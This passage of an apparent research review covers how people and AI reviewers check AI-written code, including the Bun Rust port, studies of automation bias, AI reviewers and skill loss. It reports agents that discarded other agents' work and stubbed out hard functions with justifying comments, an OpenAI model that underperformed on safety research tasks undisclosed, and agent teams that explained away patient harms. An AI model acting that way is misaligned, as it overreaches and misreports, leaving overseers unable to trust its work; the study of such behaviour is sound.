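Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions. About two minutes into the full translation, some agents ran commands that set aside or discarded other agents' unsaved work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when the goal was to get the code to compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. In the KAIST terms, Sumner did a lot of monitoring and teaching but little manual fixing, preferring to correct the process that had produced the bad code.

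Compiler errors and the existing tests determined most of the smaller decisions. At one stage, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through file by file. Then they turned to Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform, after making sure the tests were really running. Nobody could have read a million new lines closely in that time. Sumner compared much of the old and new code side by side and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between them.

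A port is easy to specify because the old program shows what the new one should do. If it's unclear how Bun should treat a strange piece of text, an agent can run the old version and copy the result. Bun's tests also worked on both versions because they were written in TypeScript, not Zig. The refund button has no earlier version to run, and matching the shop's existing software perfectly wouldn't be enough to determine whether to refund €20 or €13.33.

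Even so, the tests missed some mistakes. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. In one, the new version crashed on a stray byte at the end of some text, which the old version had ignored. In another, an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. The old program handled both cases correctly, but none of the million checks covered them.

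Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. They would never have done it, because Bun couldn't go that long without new features and fixes. The port's value therefore lies in its improvements, including fixes for 128 bugs in the previous version, rather than in three salaries saved for Anthropic. METR tried to capture this difference between speed and value in its survey.

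In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz argues that other teams can repeat the method if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and money to spend on an uncertain result. Many teams will find the tests harder to get than the money. A team without enough tests could first ask agents to write some against the old program, but someone would still have to judge whether the tests covered enough.

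GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size would have been unaffordable before agents. GitHub connected the old and new code so that they could run together, and kept releasing new versions throughout, whereas Sumner had agents replace everything at once. Both approaches worked, so the choice depended on what each team could tolerate, such as a few months of temporary code or a single enormous change.

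Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. That leaves out the people who reviewed it. If the 128 pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each. A person can approve a change of that size in a minute, but would need days to read it properly.

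## Studies of people checking AI-written code

Catalini and colleagues expect verification to stay mostly human work. That would be reassuring if people were good at it and AI weren't about to surpass them. Researchers can test both conditions by giving human and AI reviewers code with known faults and counting how many each finds.

### How many faults programmers find

A programmer who doesn't want to read all of an agent's code can instead read assertions, which are short formal statements of what the code should guarantee. The computer tests them whenever the program runs. For the web shop, one assertion might be that the total refunded on an order never exceeds the payment. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can judge assertions. They showed 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them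 professionals, short functions with assertions that older OpenAI models had written. Each person judged ten assertions, about half of which were wrong.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, which is no better than guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. People who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted one spent 97. The hardest example was an assertion for a function that returns the items two lists share, without repeats. The assertion wrongly rejected some correct results when an item appeared twice in one of the lists, and only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the error.

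Suppose an agent gets one assertion in ten wrong, and programmers with this accuracy check 1,000 of them. They would accept 51 of the 100 wrong assertions and 665 of the 900 correct ones, rejecting the other 235 correct ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would still be wrong, compared with 10% before anyone checked. Programmers at work would know the project better and have more at stake, so they might do better.

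More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and asked 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, to review the programs. The problems ranged from clumsy structure to errors such as converting a number to base 8 instead of base 16. Developers working without AI took a median of 37 minutes and found a median of 50% of the problems. The original programs weren't AI-written, so the result describes code review in general.

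People also miss problems nobody told them to look for. Most of the 14 participants in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they didn't fully trust AI with code that affects security. Yet none mentioned security in their first request to the AI, and only two noticed a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. This fits an older experiment by Perry and colleagues, described in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

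In everyday work, many programmers don't read all the AI-written code they use. Of the 116 people who answered the survey in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% said they read every line of it thoroughly before running it. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The more careful readers reported fewer such cases, though people who think of themselves as careful may also be less likely to recall their mistakes.

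### Automation bias and review volume

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than it deserves. To test for it, Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a review from GPT-4, then a leading model, before they reviewed the code themselves. On average, GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of the problems planted in the code. The developers kept 89% of its comments, concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, and found little else. Their final reviews covered a median of 50% of the problems, the same as reviews done without AI. They reported more minor issues and took longer on average (56 minutes instead of 42), though the difference in time could be due to chance.

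GPT-4 is long out of date, but people may still fail to look beyond the AI's comments when they use newer models, because a better reviewer gives them more reason to rely on it. Tufano and colleagues suggest having reviewers write their own comments before they see the AI's. Research on other kinds of decisions supports this. According to the summary in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), people rely on AI less blindly if they have to engage with a task before seeing the AI's answer, although this takes more effort.

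Explanations from the AI don't reliably help people check its code. According to the same summary, explanations can make people rely on an AI more whether or not it is right. In the experiment by Kaufman's team, plain-English comments on the assertions didn't improve accuracy, and comments that left out part of what an assertion required made people more confident than no comment did. The effect of explanations on what people do is less clear. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers trusted the AI most when it gave the fullest explanations, but they also rejected its advice more often.

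Labelling code as AI-written also has a limited effect on how people review it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners while they reviewed human-written code, some of which was labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled parts for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of closer reading. The researchers didn't measure whether the extra time helped anyone find more faults.

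All these experiments lasted a few hours at most, but reviewers at work may see agents' code every day for years. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025 to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. It compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
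|---|---:|---:|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The median time pull requests waited for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people with a growing workload gradually stop looking closely.

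But they didn't measure the quality of the code, and the agents improved during 2025. A reviewer who keeps finding sound work has good reason to spend less time on it. If one change in 100 contains a serious fault and the reviewer catches half of them, it takes 200 reviews on average to catch one. At half an hour per review, that is 100 hours. Spending that long may be justified for payment code but not for the colour of a button. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias and fatigue as subjects that need controlled studies, so nobody yet knows how much of the change in approvals is a mistake.

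### When checking is easier than doing

In the weaker-supervisor problem, a person may have to judge the work of an AI more capable than they are. Some checks, like the nightly total of refunds, need far less skill than the work itself. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, give the example of apps with a graphical interface, which may take a long time to build but are easy to try out. The shop's owner doesn't need to know programming to notice that the refund button does nothing.

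How hard it is to check code depends on the fault. If the code refunds €133.30 for a shirt instead of €13.33, a test that compares the two amounts will fail. Writing that test takes skill, but anyone can see from the failure that something is wrong.

The double refund from two browser tabs is much harder to catch. If the fault appears in one run out of 1,000, 100 test runs will miss it about 90% of the time, and a tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. To find it by reading the code, someone has to imagine two requests overlapping. But once somebody has found the fault, they can write a test that forces the requests to overlap and fails every time. A less skilled supervisor can therefore confirm a fault that an AI reviewer reports, but can't easily confirm a report that there are no faults.

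A wrong but plausible requirement causes no failure. If an agent decides that a returned shirt always earns its €20 list price, the code and the tests can both follow that rule. An AI reviewer might question the rule, but it can't learn from the code what the owner wanted. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) compares AI review of both kinds of mistake. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a leap-year error, in every run. Other functions broke professional rules that didn't appear in the code, such as how to divide an insurance premium. Detection of these mistakes ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how obscure the rule was. In all five runs on an interest-rate function, Claude raised an unrelated concern and declared the calculation correct. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the "weaker" supervisor can be the better judge of a requirement. The shop's owner may be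 the only person who can spot the €20 mistake, even if they know nothing about locks.

A supervisor also can't assume that an agent has done its best. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research tasks without disclosing it. A long record of activity or a detailed account of obstacles is therefore weak evidence of effort. Independent tests can show whether the result works, but they may not reveal that the agent could have produced a better one.

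### People, AI reviewers and both together

AI reviewers have improved quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past changes to public projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the rest were found later. An AI agent reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug, and it counted as finding the bug if one of its top five comments identified it. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, and each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

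The table compares this result with the earlier experiment by Tufano's team. That experiment also had a third condition, in which the researchers gave developers a review that covered every planted problem and told them an AI had written it.

| Reviewer and material | People alone | AI alone | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, planted problems | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| Supposed AI with a complete review, planted problems | 50% | 100% | usually 100% |
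| Claude Opus 5, known bugs | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |

In the bottom row, people score 50% only because of how the researchers chose the bugs. Nobody worked alongside the AI, so the combined figure adds the half of the bugs that people caught at the time to the 64.2% of the other half that the AI found. That figure is accurate only if people would search just as well after reading the AI's comments, which the GPT-4 experiment gives us reason to doubt.

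The same data show that the human contribution is shrinking fast. Claude Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Those bugs are half of the total, so people add about 10 percentage points to what the AI finds alone. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, missed 40.9%, so people would have added about 20 points. Newer models have appeared since Opus 5.

By 2024, adding a person to an AI reviewer no longer raised the number of bugs found in some settings. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes AI models that OpenAI trained to criticise code. The models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review it. Contractors working with the models caught about as many bugs as the models alone, but reported fewer that didn't exist. People given the complete review in Tufano's experiment had even less to add. They generally kept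 all of its comments and took 57 minutes on average, compared with 42 for those who had no AI review.

Rejecting false alarms is useful but hard to measure, and the 82.1% figure doesn't include it. Rejecting them isn't easy, even for experts. When three expert developers labelled 60 AI reviews for *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement.

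AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines alone. Both are common in companies. Yang and colleagues also tested the reviewers on 800 changes from one large company's private code, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in those changes were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects. The AI may have lacked the knowledge of the wider system that a long-serving programmer would have.

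People did better than the AI at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability faults. These results favour relying more on AI to find dangerous faults and more on people to judge maintainability. Some of the AI's weaknesses may also be cheap to fix. The agents rarely ran the code they were reviewing, and detection improved by up to 5.8%, at 10% higher cost, when their instructions encouraged more exploration.

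Agents can also find faults in their own work. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a program called a solver to prove that 89 pieces of AI-written code had security flaws. The study then asked the model that had written each piece to review it, and the models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable. They missed the other 19, so Catalini and colleagues are right to worry about shared blind spots, but a second look by the same model is still useful.

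### Mutation testing and proof

People who can't read all the code can rely more on its tests, provided the tests are good. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, concludes that AI-written tests can run and pass yet detect fewer faults than tests written by people. Supervisors therefore need a way to check how well the tests detect faults.

Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests catch faults. A tool makes many copies of the code, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on all of them. For example, the refund code might allow a refund if total refunds would be less than or equal to the payment, and the tool might change this to "less than". A test that refunds €10 on a €40 order passes on both versions, but a test that refunds the full €40 fails on the altered copy. The mutation score is the share of altered copies that the tests catch,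 and each copy they miss may indicate a missing test.

Mutation testing helps a weaker supervisor, who can ask an agent to deal with the surviving mutants (deliberate code changes that the tests didn't catch) without knowing how to write payment code. It also replaces a judgement that people make badly. When Kaufman and colleagues asked participants to rate how completely each correct assertion described its function, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with a mutation-based measure.

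But a mutation tool can alter only code that exists. If the refund code contains a lock and the tool removes it, tests that try one refund at a time will still pass, which shows that they don't cover simultaneous refunds. If the agent never wrote a lock, the tests can get a perfect mutation score even though the code still allows a double refund. Some altered copies also behave exactly like the original, and someone has to recognise that they need no new test.

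A machine-checked proof can rule out a fault completely. A person or an AI writes a formal specification and a proof that the code meets it in every case the specification covers. A small program called a proof checker then verifies each step, so nobody has to understand the proof or trust its author. For example, if the specification covers simultaneous requests, a proof that refunds never exceed the payment rules out the double refund, even if tests would rarely have triggered it.

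People still have to judge whether the specification matches what they intended. A program that refuses every refund meets the specification that refunds never exceed what the customer paid. An agent could also prove that the code always refunds €20 for the shirt, but that wouldn't show that €20 is the right amount. The assertions in the experiment by Kaufman's team are short formal specifications, so the 49% result is a warning about people's ability to make this judgment.

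Concrete examples may make that work easier. Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten programmers to think aloud while they judged 50 assertions. When participants decided an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through a case in which it failed. Of the 12 judgments they based partly on intuition, 7 were wrong. A tool could therefore show the shop's owner a few cases that the specification allows, such as a customer who buys three shirts for €40, returns one and gets €20 back. The owner could object without reading formal language. None of these studies tested such a tool, and it would still have to pick the cases that matter.

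### Whether a coding background helps

Some knowledge of computing seems to help people work with agents, even when they never see the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues asked 100 students who had taken an introductory computing course to build small web apps by describing them to an agent and trying out the results. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and the researchers hid the code. A grader scored the apps without knowing who had made them.

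| Test score | Correlation with app score | After adjusting for general reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer science | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Writing | 0.29 | 0.19 |

After the adjustment, the result for writing was no longer statistically significant. Computer science scores alone accounted for about 15% of the variation in app scores, and the two tests together accounted for 21%. A school could reasonably treat this as a reason to teach both subjects, but couldn't use it to predict how a particular student will do. Students who reported using language models more often did slightly worse, so familiarity with AI doesn't explain the advantage. Students with stronger computer science may have been better at describing behaviour precisely or thinking of cases to try, but a correlation can't show this.

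Background mattered less in *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), which gave 54 computer science students a list of requirements for a game similar to noughts and crosses. Among students who wrote the code themselves with a chatbot's help, those who knew more about web programming met more of the requirements. Among students with an agent, prior knowledge made no clear difference to the result, though it still predicted how well they understood the code they handed in. The two studies may disagree because these students could paste a ready-made list into the agent, while students in the other study had to describe what they had seen in a sample app. If so, a programming background helps most when nobody has yet written a good specification.

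Experience is a weak predictor of how well people find faults. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience or skill in Python improved accuracy. In Tufano's experiment, developers with more years of programming were more confident in their reviews but found no more of the planted problems. Both experiments used small, unfamiliar programs, so they may miss the advantage of knowing a large system well. Experience may also affect how much people check. In the *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* survey, about one in ten respondents with up to seven years' experience said they read every line, compared with about half of those with eight years or more.

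### Supervising a team of agents

Programmers increasingly supervise several agents at once, and agents that behave well alone may behave worse in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager agent and eight coding agents. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

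The researchers had made the two goals incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points or less for two less capable models. The records of the teams' work pointed to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the whole program, and if they found a harm outside their own part, they more often ignored it or explained it away.

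Having the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most effective remedy was to make one coding agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write a safety document for the whole team. Srinivasan and colleagues judged success by whether the team behaved like a single agent, but the single agent may not have made the right choice either. A person still has to decide how many missed cases are acceptable.

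The web shop could have the same problem if one agent wrote the refund page, another the payment code and a third the order records. Each part might pass its own tests even though nobody had tested two refunds at once. The programmer could make one agent responsible for testing the whole system, and also compare refunds with payments every night in case that agent missed something.

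## Experiments on what programmers learn when AI writes the code

By the early 1980s, computers handled much of the routine control of industrial plants and aircraft, while people watched and stepped in when something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this arrangement gives operators too little practice to take over well. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Because the machine does the normal running, the operator takes over mainly in unusual situations, which demand more skill.

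Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect operators to do badly when they have to intervene. Physical skills get worse without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone can't replace practice. The operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never have to intervene.

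Suppose an agent looks after the web shop's payment code for a year and fixes every fault except one. A programmer then has to fix the hardest fault of the year after a year without practice. The comparison with a plant isn't exact, though, because a plant operator may have only minutes to act, while the programmer can switch off the refund button and spend a day reading the code, or ask another company's agent to try.

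Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Losing a skill, or deskilling, is a different problem from never acquiring it and calls for different experiments. To measure deskilling, researchers have to test experienced people before and after they start relying on AI. To measure how AI affects newcomers' learning, they can randomly assign learners to work with or without it. Nearly all the experiments with programmers are of the second type.

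### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming. An asynchronous program starts one job and works on others while it waits for, say, a reply from the payment company. To spot the double refund from two browser tabs, a programmer has to understand how overlapping jobs behave.

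The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs. One printed a message every second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Half the participants had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on reading code, debugging and the concepts behind Trio. About a third of the people told not to use AI in one pilot study, and about a quarter in the other, had used it anyway, so Shen and Tamkin switched to a platform that let them check screen recordings.

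The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which supported the research. The gap may be slightly smaller, because the paper gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points. The averages differed by about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

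The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. All the AI users completed both programs. Four people in the group without AI ran out of time on the second, but that group still learned more.

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned to debug by running into errors and fixing them. The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI, and the group without AI had many more errors caused by misunderstanding Trio. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison of question types is weaker evidence than the overall result because Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned it.

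Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior" software engineers, but the paper's table shows that 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, 19 for four to six years, and only 4 for one to three. Some may have been junior in their jobs, since years of coding can include school and hobbies. But the experiment mainly shows what happens when people who can already program learn an unfamiliar tool. It provides little evidence about beginners, although participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

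Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
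| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The table suggests that people can use AI without learning less. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the people without AI and were a little faster. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the patterns may partly reflect who was curious or already understood similar libraries. The highest score also comes from only two people. A teacher could use the table to decide which habits to test, but it doesn't show that teaching someone those habits would raise their score by 30 or 40 points.

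### Understanding a program the agent wrote

A programmer may not need to master a library if they understand the program they are responsible for. Balepur and colleagues tested this with the 54 students who built a game similar to noughts and crosses. The agent, running GPT-4.1, edited the students' files directly. The chatbot couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so students who used it had to write or adapt the code themselves.

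The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. They did worse on three of the four types of question, including which functions their program contained and what a piece of code was for. They did not do worse at predicting how the game would behave if someone changed a given piece of code. A supervisor needs that skill more than the ability to remember which of two equivalent snippets is in the file.

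Everyone then had 20 minutes to extend their game using only the chatbot. They had to add a reset button, a new way to win and coloured symbols. The students who had used the agent did slightly better, even though they understood their code less well. The result reversed when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each student's first program. If two students' games each met 12 of the original 15 requirements, the student who had used the chatbot would be expected to extend theirs more successfully. Using the agent had apparently given students better first programs but left them less able to extend them.

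The adjusted result may partly reflect differences in ability, because a student who meets 12 requirements with little help is probably a stronger programmer than one who meets 12 with an agent. Balepur and colleagues also adjusted for scores on a short web-programming test, but such a test can't capture every difference in ability. The unadjusted result is also relevant to a manager whose team keeps the agent's code and benefits from the better starting point, while a teacher may care more about the adjusted result, which compares what students can do from the same starting point.

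Reviewing the agent's edits didn't fully make up for not writing the code. The seven students who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for the six who accepted edits automatically. The seven had also known more about web programming beforehand, yet their average was still below the chatbot group's. Most students still preferred the agent, and some saw no reason to learn to do what it could do for them.

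### Longer tests and null results

A quiz straight after a task may miss what people learn more slowly. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, came closest to repeating Shen and Tamkin's experiment with a delayed quiz. They gave 55 students, mostly beginners, three short exercises in the programming language C, with either ChatGPT-4.5 or web search. The students answered ten questions about the exercises immediately afterwards and again 48 hours later.

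| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on the exercises | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

The ChatGPT users didn't forget faster than the others, so the difference seems to have arisen during the exercises. After two days, 41% of them couldn't recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. They had also spent only about 16 minutes on the exercises, while the others spent 24. Some of the gap may therefore come from less time with the material rather than from how ChatGPT explained it. Students might catch up if they spent the eight minutes they saved on another exercise.

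Other experiments found no harm. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of people learning Python. In a 2023 trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 had ten sessions with or without an AI that wrote code. The AI users did far better during training, and both groups scored about the same on a test without AI, 61% and 63%. A week later, the AI users were if anything slightly better at modifying code. In two 2025 experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, university students who had practised with ChatGPT scored 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations higher on a coding test without it, though neither difference was statistically significant.

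In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, AI helped students learn. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the later difference was only marginally significant. Some students admitted breaking the rules on the first test, and excluding them cut the initial gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Across 14 other studies, most of them not about programming, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations.

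Both experiments used GPT-4o, so a better model does not explain the contrast with Shen and Tamkin. The bigger difference was in how people used it. In the essay experiment, 61% of the AI users only worked alongside it, mostly asking for explanations, and 9% only had it do the work. Students with and without AI also spent about the same time on the topic. In the Trio experiment, half of the 24 people in the table relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and everyone was told to finish as fast as they could. A workplace that counts finished tasks is more like the Trio experiment.

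The experiments also measured different kinds of learning. Shen and Tamkin deliberately left code writing out of their quiz, while the Python studies tested whether people could write or modify code. An AI user could learn to write simple programs but still be poor at diagnosing faults in them.

A null result from ordinary teaching is harder to interpret. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) compared the assignment scores of successive groups of students on one course, including a group from before generative AI, and found no significant difference. But students could resubmit an assignment until it passed every test, and almost everyone got a high score. Scores would stay high whether students were learning as much as before or having AI do the exercises.

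All these experiments used models far behind today's. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents need less participation from the user. The experiment by Balepur's team gives this some support, though it measured understanding of one program rather than a lasting skill. A better model makes fewer mistakes for people to learn from, but it may also be a better tutor. Experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can't show which effect is larger.

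### Practice records from Codeforces

Programmers develop their skills over years, and researchers can't easily forbid a large group from using AI for that long. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) instead studied the 2018–2025 records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website for practising and competing at programming puzzles. Like chess players, competitors have a rating that rises or falls with their contest results.

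Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for indirect signs in practice sessions. Someone who pastes in an AI's solution should solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per solved problem and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao combined these three signs into one score and compared it with how much each person's rating had changed since ChatGPT's release.

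Two elite contests admit finalists through earlier rounds and ban AI during the finals. Among 5,283 users who hadn't appeared at those finals, those with stronger signs of AI use improved less. Users whose AI-use score was one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain of 300. Among 1,407 users who had reached the finals, the link was much weaker and could have been due to chance.

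Yao attributes the difference to screening. Suppose half the people who practise with AI ask it for explanations but solve the problems themselves, while the other half paste in its answers. If a qualifying round without AI admits mainly people from the first group, a researcher who studies only the finalists will conclude that AI does no harm, because most of the people it harmed never qualified. Similarly, a company that hires through a supervised coding test without AI may find that its staff learn well with AI, but it can infer little from that about the applicants it rejected.

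Finalists may even benefit. Among competitors who started after GitHub Copilot's release in 2021, those whose practice had shifted more towards the AI pattern were on teams that scored higher in a contest without AI. The effect was small, about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8 for these competitors' teams. The group included only 67 people, and the link within it narrowly missed statistical significance.

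Observational data like these can't show that AI caused either result. People who were already losing interest may have turned to AI, in which case they would have improved less anyway. Yao adjusted for users' earlier ratings, but not for motivation, which the records don't contain. A randomised experiment largely avoids this problem because it assigns AI by chance, so both groups should include similar numbers of motivated people.

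The signs of AI use are also uncertain. The change in practice didn't begin when Copilot or ChatGPT was released, and it was largest on fairly hard problems, which Yao would expect AI to be least able to get right on the first attempt. Some of it may reflect a gradual change in how people practise. Yao calls the difference between finalists and others only suggestive, partly because many users had stopped practising and dropped out of the analysis. When Yao included more of the less active users, finalists with stronger signs of AI use also improved less.

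The records are a reason to distrust studies of people who have already passed a demanding test, but they are only weak evidence of how much skill everyone else loses by using AI.

### Experienced programmers

There is even less evidence that experienced programmers lose skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found only industry data on code and people's own reports, neither of which can show that AI caused a loss of skill. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors' detection rate for adenomas, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures without AI. But the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance didn't clearly decline.

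Engineers in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that when they worked with AI, they used the debugger less, read less documentation, broke problems into parts less often and reviewed other developers' code less. The drop in reviewing casts some doubt on the common view that reading code will replace writing it. These reports don't show that the engineers became worse at these skills, though Bainbridge's argument would lead us to expect it.

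Following programmers for longer doesn't show what they've learned if researchers only ask for their opinions. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 completed both questionnaires. They propose "supervisory engineering work" as a new category, but they didn't test whether the engineers could still program without AI. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) covers online discussions in which developers describe a collective loss of skill, and one shares Catalini and colleagues' worry about where new experts will come from.

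An experiment with patent lawyers suggests that experts don't necessarily lose skill when they use AI. Yao describes a three-month trial in which practising lawyers drafted documents with or without AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI outperformed those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or poorly, so AI may have taught some of them and done the work that others would have learned from. Three months may be too short for deskilling to appear, and lawyers who draft with AI still read and rewrite a lot of text, which may help them keep their skills.

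A similar trial with programmers would test how well experienced developers program without AI, randomly assign some of them to use agents for a year, and then test everyone again. It would be hard to run, since METR found that many developers refuse to do even half their tasks without AI.

### Whether a supervisor needs the missing knowledge

People might also lose skills they no longer need. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* leaves open whether breaking problems into parts matters when someone is directing an AI. The Trio quiz covered some things that are easy to look up or ask an agent about, such as how the library reports an error. Understanding the problems that overlapping jobs can cause is harder to replace, because a supervisor who lacks it may not think to ask whether two refund requests could interfere with each other.

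People who score lower on the quiz aren't necessarily worse at supervising AI. Kaufman's team and Tufano's team found no sign that more experienced programmers caught more faults, at least in small, unfamiliar programs. Shen and Tamkin chose to test debugging and code reading because these skills seemed important for overseeing AI, but their participants never had to do any overseeing.

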